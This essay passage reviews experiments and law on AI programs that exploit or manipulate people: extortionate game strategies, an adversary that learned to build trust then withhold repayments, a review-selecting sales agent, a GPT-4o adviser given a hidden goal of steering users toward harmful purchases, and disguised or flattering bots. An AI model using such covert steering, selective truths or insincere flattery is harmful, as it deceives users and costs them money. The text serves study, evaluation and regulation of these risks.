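In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues found conditions in which most people did give in. They had 256 students in China play against the same strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs. Half played about 60 rounds and half about 500. Half knew they were playing a computer program, while the others were told only that they had a fixed opponent.

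The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when people played 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. In that condition, the extortionate program averaged 59 points a round on the running example's scale, and the generous one averaged 45. People cooperated about equally often with both, in 68% of rounds with the extortionate program and 65% with the generous one. Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

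The programs' fixed ratios imply that people averaged about 33 points a round with extortionate programs, compared with 55 with generous ones. People who gave in to extortion still did better than they would have by defecting in every round.

Neither a longer game nor knowing that the opponent was a computer was enough on its own for extortion to earn more than generosity. In 60 rounds against a known computer, the extortionate and generous programs earned about the same. In 500 rounds against an unidentified opponent, the generous program did clearly better, and cooperation with the extortionate program declined over time. The short games with an unidentified opponent gave the same result as the German experiment, so differences between the participants probably don't explain why the two studies disagree.

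Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people need many rounds to learn how a partner that acts partly at random responds to them. People may also be less inclined to demand fairness from a partner they know is a computer. Participants who knew they were playing a program were more likely to cooperate after it defected. They may also have realized that retaliating would not change how a fixed program plays.

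This complicates the case for telling people that their partner is a machine. The machine label made people cooperate less with a program that was willing to cooperate in the earlier S++ experiment, and made them give in to a program that exploited them in this one. But concealing the machine would not have protected their earnings, because the person's score rises and falls with the extortionate program's. Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that people can avoid being extorted only if they can leave the game, which neither experiment allowed.

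People also try to extort one another, with mixed success. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that extortion worked only in games where it was part of an equilibrium, and that it caused cooperation to break down in other games. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones until the experimenters added a €10 bonus for outcompeting a partner. Extortion was profitable in one version of the game in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where extortionate players' partners earned 16.1 cents on average and other players' partners earned 22.1.

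A company's program could have an advantage over most human extortioners because it can hold to a demand indefinitely and losing money to an angry customer does not upset it. Its owner may still care about the loss, particularly if customers can go elsewhere.

### Learning to steer a person

Extortion follows a formula that its designer works out in advance. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead trained programs to discover how to steer people. Their method has four steps:

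1. Record many people doing a task under ordinary conditions.
2. Train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier ones.
3. Use this network as a simulated person, and train a second program, the adversary, by rewarding it whenever the simulated person does what the designer wants.
4. Let the adversary interact with real people.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned them a cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could decide when each reward was available. To steer people toward a target square, it made that square's rewards available when people were likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards available when they were unlikely to choose that one. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time.

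The adversary's success depended on how well it had learned to predict its target. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm produced a rate of 58% against the simulated person, compared with 76% for the one trained on human data.

The second task required people to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials by changing only the order of the symbols. It received no information about how the current participant was responding. The errors did not cost participants money.

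The third task, a trust game, comes closest to a repeated social dilemma. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units, worth one cent each, and could invest any amount with the program. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the program chose whether to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. A person who invested all 20 units would get 30 back if the program returned half of the 60, but only 15 if it returned a quarter.

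One adversarial agent learned to maximize its own earnings from 209 people who invested with it over repeated rounds. It made large repayments early on, especially to people who invested little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that chose its repayments at random. The agent learned to build trust and then exploit it without being programmed to do so, and it made no verbal promises.

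People may not have lost money overall, despite the adversary's higher earnings. Investing triples the money, so a person can receive an unfair share and still finish with more than the 200 units they would have had by investing nothing. They did lose money in any round where the adversary returned nothing or a quarter, including the last.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. In a test with another 155 people, it reduced the earnings gap. Its early repayments also encouraged people to invest more, but the goal was to give the extra money back. The same ability to predict people can therefore help or harm them, depending on the goal the designer sets.

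A person who sees only their own rewards can't easily tell which goal a program has. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to audit reward schedules for hidden steering. Such an audit would mainly help regulators or others who can examine how the system hands out rewards.

### Steering with selected facts

A program can also steer people by choosing which true things to tell them. In *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (Raifer, Rotman and colleagues, 2021), the program acts as a travel agent who offers a customer ten hotels, one after another. For each hotel, it receives seven guest reviews with their scores and shows the customer the text of one. The customer then accepts or rejects the hotel.

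The agent earns one point for every hotel the customer accepts. A customer who accepts gets one of the hotel's seven review scores, drawn at random, minus 8, and so loses points whenever the score is below 8. If the customer rejects the hotel, both players get nothing. Because the customer learns the result after each decision, overselling one hotel may make the next harder to sell.

Raifer and colleagues built an agent that predicts how the customer will react to each review and searches for the choice that should bring the most sales over the rest of the game. They compared it with a simple agent that always showed the highest-scoring review. Each played with 100 people:

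| | Hotels accepted out of 10 | Customer's average points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 7.44 | 1.03 |
| Agent that always showed the best review | 8.03 | 2.21 |

Customers who met the trained agent earned 1.18 points less than those who met the simple agent, although the trained agent sold fewer hotels. This seems to be partly because it was better at selling the four worst hotels, where customers could expect to lose, and worse at selling the six best. On average, customers still earned slightly more than they would have by rejecting every hotel.

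The simple agent's lead came mostly from customers who accepted nine or ten hotels. Among those who accepted eight or fewer, the two agents had almost the same sales, and their customers earned 0.70 and 0.72 points. The result therefore does not show that training made the agent generally more persuasive. Random scores and differences between the two groups of customers may also explain some of the gap in earnings.

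The trained agent could make a poor hotel look appealing through its choice of review. In games with simulated customers, 93% of the reviews it chose for low-scoring hotels praised the location, and just over half praised access to the metro. Real guests wrote these comments, but the customer could still be misled because the agent had seen all seven reviews and showed only the one that suited it.

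### Advisers with a hidden aim

Language models can also discuss a decision and answer objections. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each of three scenarios offered one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but high fees later.

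Participants rated the options, talked with an adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One version of the adviser had instructions to help the participant. A second had a hidden goal of steering the participant to a harmful option. It would receive 100 points for one particular harmful option, 50 for another and nothing for the good one. A third had the same hidden goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three had information about the participant's personality.

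The share of cases in which people switched to a harmful option was as follows:

| Decision | Helpful adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Emotional problems | 13% | 42% | 42% |

The paper gives two inconsistent sets of purchase figures. The table uses those from the detailed results, but the paper's summary gives 36% for the helpful adviser and 62% for the one with only a hidden goal. The difference between the two advisers is large in both sets.

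Giving the model a list of tactics as well as a hidden goal made no detectable difference to how often people switched. The model without the list was still told to reason about the user's vulnerabilities and could choose its own methods, so this result doesn't show that tactics are useless. It does suggest that someone who wants a manipulative adviser doesn't need to know much psychology.

Most people didn't notice that the adviser was working against them. In the purchase scenarios, 87% found the adviser with only a hidden goal helpful, compared with 98% for the honest one. Satisfaction was a poor guide to people's interests here, as it was in the persona experiments. When participants described their experience afterward, 13% of those with the hidden-goal adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose adviser also had the list.

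All the choices in this experiment were hypothetical, so nobody lost money. When people have to pay for a product, they may take more care or look it up before buying. The experiment also had no group without an adviser. The helpful adviser led people to the good option in about 30% of cases, so the comparison combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice.

### Persuasion that moves real money

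Conversation with an AI can change what people do with real money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The 19 canvassers in its test of attitude change had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. They moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

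In a further test, people could donate from a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average share donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21 pence per person. That was 14.7 points more than the canvassers achieved (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

People who donated had less money for themselves, but many may have been glad to support the charity once they knew what a donation could do, so this isn't a loss in the same sense as paying for a worthless product. The experiment shows that an AI can persuade people to give up small sums, and that experience with human persuaders is a poor guide to how persuasive an AI can be. It doesn't show that an AI could persuade people to accept an unfair deal, or to keep accepting one after seeing the results.

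### Combining talk with exploitation

The extortion experiments show that people can lose out in a repeated dilemma, but the programs they played against could not talk. Talk did influence people in the experiments on reviews, advice and donations, but none of these involved a repeated dilemma. The claim that a talking program could keep a person in a losing arrangement for many rounds is therefore an inference, though some experiments come close to testing it.

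The block-sharing robot pressed for the larger share, but people still did better when it talked than when it stayed silent. The selfish language model described earlier broke its agreements, but people met each partner only once, so it could not try to regain the trust of someone it had betrayed.

In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, de Melo and Terada report that people cooperated more with a tit-for-tat partner whose expressions signaled cooperative intentions. The effect might be stronger when a partner looks friendly but plays an extortionate strategy, because people try harder to interpret mixed signals. Alternatively, they might decide that the friendliness is false and ignore it.

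In the Chinese extortion experiment, the people who knew they faced a computer took hundreds of rounds to reach high cooperation. An extortionate program could shorten this by telling its partner something that expressions can't convey: "If you always cooperate, you'll earn almost twice as much as if you never do." This is true in the running example, where the partner would earn 38 points instead of 20. But the message leaves out that the program would earn 75, and that the partner could have earned 60 with a fair program.

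People who cooperate with a talking AI no matter what it does would be the easiest to exploit. Anwar and Georgalos estimated what share of participants did this, but their AI seldom defected first, so it is unclear how long those people would have kept cooperating with a program that exploited them.

Talk could also make extortion fail sooner. If a program fully described its rule, people would learn of an imbalance that they might otherwise need many rounds to detect, and the resistance in the German experiment suggests that some would refuse to cooperate. An experiment could separate these effects by having the same extortionate program play in silence, describe only the benefit of cooperating, or disclose both players' expected earnings. If only the message about the benefit of cooperating led people to cooperate more and earn less than they would with a fair partner, that selective message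 would be responsible for the loss.

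## When influence counts as manipulation, and which rules apply

Most definitions of manipulation cover lies that get people to act against their own interests. They differ on whether influence counts as manipulation when it is truthful, open, unintended or good for the person, and many messages in repeated games are at least one of these. For example, if an extortionate program truthfully tells its partner only about the benefit of cooperating, whether this is manipulation depends on the definition.

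### Three definitions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They reason that people who know about an argument, an offer or even a threat can take it into account, so the decision remains theirs. People can't take influence into account if they don't notice it.

Susser and colleagues give an example in which friends parade fine martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. They don't count this as manipulation, because the drinker can see the temptation. In another example, friends who want the drinker to stay sober share articles about the calories in alcohol without revealing why. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though the drinker would agree that the resulting choice is better. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that the hidden influence works by exploiting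 weaknesses in how the person makes decisions.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask when an AI system manipulates people without its designers intending it. They describe four elements that a definition could include:

- **Incentive:** influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. This does not require a mind.
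- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off.

Influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation, though this is not a full definition. Influence that people know about can be called persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. The paper also separates harm to the decision process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation harms the process even if the outcome is good. Rational persuasion can still lead to a harmful outcome, for example if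 someone is given good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal but does not know that the child is allergic to one ingredient.

| | Must the influence be hidden? | Must it be intended? | Must the outcome be harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Susser and colleagues** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Carroll and colleagues** | Probably | Left open | Left open |
| **El-Sayed and colleagues** | No | No | No |

Guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that hidden influence is more often manipulative, but cites guilt trips as a case where covertness is a poor guide. Someone may know that a partner is trying to make them feel guilty and give in anyway. Susser and colleagues reply that such a person either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or gave in for bad reasons. This reply keeps manipulation separate from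 other kinds of influence, but it offers little protection against pressure that people notice and still find hard to ignore.

However, a definition that doesn't require secrecy could cover too much ordinary speech. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic images of the dangers of smoking, which appeal to emotion and may give people no new information, yet don't seem clearly manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that many conversations mix reasons with manipulation, as when a fitness coach explains the health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body.

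If secrecy matters, it is still unclear how much a person needs to know about an influence. Susser and colleagues recount that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology behind them. They think it need not, because people can roughly guess why the warnings are there and how they work. An influence is hidden when it makes such reasonable assumptions wrong. By this standard, S# doesn't have to explain how it selects its phrases, but letting people assume that a program is human is a problem.

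### Four questions about a message

These definitions suggest four questions about messages in a game. Is the message true? Does the person know who or what sent it? Does it work by giving the person reasons? Does it leave the person worse off than a fair alternative would?

Whether a message harms someone depends on the comparison. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Suppose a partner would never have cooperated with the extortionate program, but does so after being told that cooperation earns more points. The partner now earns 38 points a round instead of 20, so the message has helped. But the partner would earn 60 points a round with a fair program, 22 more than with the extortionate one. The message and the strategy behind it therefore need separate tests.

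The table applies the questions to six difficult cases. In all but the fifth, the person knows the partner is a machine.

| Case | True? | Sender known? | Works through reasons? | Worse off than under a fair alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the plan is unfair |
| Threat that the program will carry out | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it relies on fear | Only if it enforces an unfair plan |
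| Apology without regret | Not if taken literally | Yes | Partly | Not because of the apology alone |
| Praise used to secure compliance | Often unfounded | Yes | Mostly not | Depends on what the person agrees to |
| Concealed machine that raises both players' earnings | Not about the sender | No | Partly | Not in points |
| Friendly partner that takes the larger share | Possibly | Yes | Partly | Yes, if a fairer split was available |

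### Proposals and threats

When S# proposes "Let's always play…" and names the moves, the message normally describes what the program is about to do. The person can check the plan against the payoffs and refuse it. This would count as persuasion under all three definitions.

If S# openly proposes to take 80 points a round and leave its human partner 30, the offer is unfair, but the person can see its terms. El-Sayed and colleagues have a separate category, exploitation, for unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances, and an unfair offer fits better there than under manipulation.

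A true message can still mislead. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tries to keep a traveler off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. A player who knows all the payoffs can often work out what a proposal leaves out, but this is much harder when the missing fact is the program's own rule, as in the extortion experiments. Omitting the rule's effect on the partner's earnings is therefore more serious than failing to repeat numbers already on the screen.

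The definitions disagree more sharply about threats. El-Sayed and colleagues classify threats as manipulative and place them in the group of mechanisms they consider most likely to cause harm. Susser and colleagues classify a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative as coercion rather than manipulation, because the target still understands the choice. They consider a threat manipulative if it is a bluff, as when a manager threatens to fire staff without the authority to do so.

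The best argument for allowing honest threats is that they give people a reason to act, and people who know about a penalty in advance can avoid it.

However, a threat may work by frightening people instead of informing them. Oudah and colleagues gave their insulting persona phrases that included "listen to me or U WILL REGRET BEING BORN", but the actual penalty was a lower score for a while. The courteous persona's warning of a small penalty was much more accurate. A designer can avoid most of this problem by stating what the penalty is and when it will end.

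Accurate wording does not make the terms fair. S# could honestly threaten to punish anyone who rejects the plan that gives it 80 points and its partner 30. A partner who otherwise expects 20 might reasonably accept. If nothing is hidden or false, the objection is to the demand. Carroll and colleagues note that punishment strategies could make coercion by algorithms a problem, and that researchers have studied such coercion less than manipulation.

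### Apologies and praise

After punishing a partner, the courteous persona could send "I'm really sorry I had to do that". S# has no state that corresponds to regret. It sends the phrase because its rules link an apology to punishing someone. The designers were following Dale Carnegie's advice to admit mistakes quickly, although the punishment was not a mistake under the program's rules.

Whether this counts as deception depends partly on whose intentions matter. Carroll and colleagues describe a broad consensus that a deceiver intends someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. S# has no beliefs about its own feelings, so under this definition only its designers could be deceivers. El-Sayed and colleagues don't require intent. They hold that AI systems have no emotions, so messages that suggest otherwise always carry a risk of deception.

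One defense of the apology is that people may read it as a convention. Few people who hear an automated apology for a late train believe that the loudspeaker feels bad. In the game, "sorry" could simply mean that the punishment wasn't hostile and that cooperation can resume, which is often accurate.

This defense is much weaker when people don't know their partner is a machine. Participants in the persona experiments who thought they were playing a person had good reason to take the apology literally. The plain-fact persona, which sent "I punished u" instead, did about as well, so designers have little reason to prefer the apology.

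Praise raises a similar problem. When the courteous persona accepted a proposal, it could add that the idea was what one would expect "from a generous person like u". Oudah and colleagues based this phrase partly on Carnegie's advice to give people a fine reputation to live up to. The program did not check whether the person had been generous, so it could have praised the generosity of someone who had just asked for the larger share.

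Thanking a partner after a round of cooperation is different because the partner can connect the thanks to something they did. The rule that triggers the message still matters, because S# sends thanks when its own payoff is satisfactory and so could also thank a person for accepting an unfair arrangement.

Under Susser and colleagues' definition, flattery that people recognize would not count as manipulation, because they can discount it. El-Sayed and colleagues are more cautious, citing Fogg and Nass (1997), who found that flattery from a computer can improve people's view of the interaction under some conditions. They rate trust and rapport as posing an intermediate risk of harm, because trust makes people more receptive to both good arguments and manipulation.

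A ban on all unearned compliments would cover much normal politeness, and courteous messages that contained no plans had no detectable effect on cooperation in the second persona experiment. Praise is more concerning when it replaces information the person needs, or when a system learns which compliments make a particular person comply.

### A hidden machine and a friendly one

A program's disguise can be manipulative even if the program makes honest proposals, keeps its promises and leaves both players with more money than they would otherwise have earned. The definitions by Susser and colleagues and by El-Sayed and colleagues both allow this, because neither requires a bad outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues include misrepresentation of identity among the mechanisms most likely to cause harm.

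Carroll and colleagues are less definite. They point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it or even that it exists, and that it is unclear which kind of ignorance matters. They also note that influence that seems beneficial, such as making organ donation the default, may still harm people by bypassing their judgment.

The case for permitting the disguise is that it may prevent a prejudice from costing both players money. *Autonomy and online manipulation* offers some support by arguing that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. On this view, critics need evidence beyond the disguise itself to show a loss of autonomy. The deceived player still understands the payoffs and can refuse to cooperate.

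In experiments, people cooperate less when they believe their partner is a bot. This makes it attractive to disguise a bot, but it is also grounds for an objection, because a program that hides its identity withholds information people would have used in deciding whether to cooperate. The objection is weaker if people have agreed in advance to play without finding out whether their partner is a bot.

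A friendly partner that takes the larger share raises a different issue, because people may understand little about the deal even if they know everything about the sender. Lower earnings alone don't make the deal unfair, since people earned less with S# than with the lenient algorithm partly because they could no longer exploit their partner. The harm is much clearer when a polite partner practices extortion.

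A fair share is not always obvious. In the game Endless, mutual cooperation gave the program 100 points and the person 67, so an unequal result could come from the rules of the game. Carroll and colleagues warn that any measure of harm involves value judgments. Evaluators should therefore choose the benchmark for fairness before they see the results.

People also accept unequal deals from friendly shops and employers without being manipulated. The stronger objection to a friendly program is that its friendliness discourages people from examining the terms. Telling them what they and the program can each expect to earn would help to test this. If they still accept, they have probably made an informed choice. If most of them stop cooperating, the program's success depended on their not knowing those earnings.

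### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the system must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting behavior in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies only when a practice meets all the conditions, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

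This makes the ban narrower than the three definitions. An honest proposal is not a manipulative technique, and a threat that a program will carry out is neither subliminal nor deceptive. An insincere apology or compliment might count as deceptive, but is unlikely to cause significant harm by itself. The disguised program that raises both players' earnings probably falls outside the ban too, unless a court finds other significant harm.

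The friendly extortionist comes closest to meeting every condition, and plausibly could if it hid its rule and caused large losses over a long relationship. Participants in the experiments lost only a few dollars or euros each, which is far too little to qualify. A commercial program could take a little from each of many customers, or a lot from one customer over several years. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that small harms can become significant as they accumulate, such as the years people lose to scrolling on their phones.

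The word "purposefully" leaves open whose purpose counts. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests several answers, including the aims of the designers, the product or the user. Another option is to ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. The choice matters for the investment program that learned to build trust and then keep people's money. Its designers had rewarded it only for its own earnings, but they could have foreseen that it might exploit people.

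A company probably can't escape the ban by showing that it never meant to manipulate anyone. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the ban applies even without intent. That fits the wording "objective or effect", but it does not settle how courts will read "purposefully". Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

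A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. It could apply even when the influence is not hidden, for example if a program openly pressed desperate customers into bad deals.

### The duty to disclose a machine

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the guidelines in a communication of 20 July 2026 and explained that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all translations were available,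 but the duty itself did not depend on their adoption.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* sets four conditions for the transparency duty to apply. The system must qualify as AI, it must communicate with people directly, those people must be natural persons, and the system's design must allow a genuine two-way exchange. Merely collecting data or giving automated responses is not enough.

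A chatbot that negotiates a plan, as GPT-5.2 did in the repeated games, would clearly meet the last condition. S# probably would too, since it interprets proposals and responds to them. It is less clear whether the duty would cover S++, which exchanged moves with people but no messages.

Where the duty to disclose applies, it applies even if the disguise would benefit the person. A general warning that a partner may be human or artificial probably isn't enough, because people must know that they are interacting with AI. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the guidelines call for disclosure at the first interaction, such as a plain notice or a permanent badge beside the input field. Calling the system an "assistant" or adding a sentence to the terms and conditions is not enough.

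Under the same guidelines, an autonomous AI agent should disclose whom it is acting for, and repeat this at key steps such as authorization. Disclosure could affect cooperation as well as honesty, since people cared more about a machine's payoff when they knew a person would receive the money. According to CMS's *EU AI Act transparency*, the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

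Article 50(1) does not regulate the quality of the deal, so an extortionate program that identifies itself as AI and names its owner can comply without revealing how it plays or what the other side earns. Disclosure would solve the problem in the fifth case in the table but not the one in the sixth.

California's bot-disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, is narrower. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to influence a commercial transaction or a vote. A bot's user is not liable under the law if they clearly disclose that it is a bot.

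This law would apply to a program that poses as human and lies about the goods it sells. It probably would not apply if the program made only honest proposals, even if customers thought it was human, because the law covers only programs that also deceive people about the content of their messages. Apologies, praise and threats matter only if they are part of such a deception. Like Article 50(1), the law does not prevent a negotiator that is openly an AI from taking most of the gains.

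### Tests for manipulation

Developers can test a system for manipulation before releasing it, but most tests examine only part of the problem. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, described several approaches in 2024. One was OpenAI's "Make Me Say", in which an AI system must get its conversation partner, played by another AI, to use a secret codeword without arousing suspicion. This tests covert influence cheaply and on a large scale, but it can't show whether people would respond the same way.

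El-Sayed and colleagues therefore recommended checking automated tests against experiments with people, and were developing such experiments themselves. In these, a model would try to persuade participants to take harmless actions, such as downloading a fake virus. Participants must not expect the attempt, because they may then become unusually cautious, but the researchers must also protect their well-being.

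El-Sayed and colleagues also recommended red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system use tactics such as fearmongering or gaslighting. Developers can use these conversations to train classifiers, which are programs that flag manipulative messages. Some classifiers need only a few examples, but the researchers warned that determined users could get around them.

A classifier given only the text would have trouble with these cases. It might flag "I will punish u for this", although the warning is true and helps the person avoid a penalty. It would probably not flag the extortionate program's statement that cooperation nearly doubles the partner's earnings. To judge that message, the classifier would also need information about the program's strategy and what a fair alternative would pay.

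The more recent experiments on advisers with a hidden aim and on fundraising come closer to measuring harm, because they recorded what people chose or gave up. But greater persuasiveness is not evidence of manipulation if the arguments are honest. Neither experiment followed the same person and AI system through many rounds, where the system could build trust and later exploit it.

### Safeguards that a game can measure

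Repeated games can fill some of this gap because the experimenter knows the payoffs and records every message and move. The simplest measure is how many of its checkable promises a program keeps. Evaluators can count threats separately, because carrying out a threat affects the partner differently from keeping a promise.

Evaluators should record how often a program keeps its promises, who gained when it broke one, and whether it announced the change of plan before acting. The rate of promise-keeping is not enough by itself, because a program could achieve a high rate by promising very little, and a low rate is not always harmful, as the Llama agents' false announcements in the Diner's Dilemma showed.

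The partner's earnings show what promise-keeping leaves out. One way to compare games with different payoffs is to calculate how much of the fair gain a partner has lost:

loss = (fair payoff − partner's payoff)/(fair payoff − payoff the partner can guarantee)

In the running example, the fair payoff is 60 and the guaranteed payoff is 20. A partner who always cooperates with the extortionate program earns 38, so the loss is (60 − 38)/(60 − 20) = 55%. If the players take turns exploiting each other, each earns 50 and the loss is 25%. Mutual defection gives a loss of 100%.

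The score alone can't show that the program caused the loss, because people sometimes refuse to cooperate even with a fair partner. Evaluators need to randomly assign people to a fair program, the program under test, or a silent version of the program under test. Comparing the talking and silent versions measures the effect of the messages, and comparing the program under test with the fair one measures how much people lose because of its strategy.

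People earned more when the block-sharing robot announced its strategy than when it did not, but less than people who could talk with each other. The first comparison alone would make the robot look generous, and the second alone would suggest that its messages did harm.

The persona and adviser experiments showed that satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for these comparisons. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to influence them, and afterward whether they approve of the change. Their answers would be more informative if they first learned how much they and the program had each earned.

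Evaluators can also use disclosure as a test. They could tell one group that their partner is a machine, tell a second group this and the machine's rule, and tell a third group both of these facts and what each side can expect to earn. If cooperation fell sharply at any step, this would show that the program had relied on people not knowing the fact added at that step. GPT-5.2 has already passed part of this test, since people mostly cooperated with it even though they knew it was an AI and it usually stated its rule.

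A fall in cooperation would not always be evidence of manipulation, since people also cooperate less with machines that treat them fairly. If the machine label reduces cooperation equally with the fair and the exploitative program, the cause is a general reluctance to cooperate with machines. If disclosing the expected earnings reduces cooperation only with the exploitative program, people have learned something they needed to know about the deal.

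Designers can also reduce a system's incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues suggest limiting what the system can do to people, changing the objective it maximizes, or training it as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of a person's mental state. S# has a simple version of the first safeguard, because its fixed phrases keep it from searching for the compliment or threat that works best on a particular person. It can still learn which strategy earns the highest payoff and choose an unfair one.

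A language model can vary its wording freely, so its developers may need to change its objective rather than its wording. The investment program trained to equalize earnings gives some reason for optimism. Such an objective is harder to define outside the laboratory, because a company knows what its own program earned but may not know what the customer gained or what a fair deal would have been.
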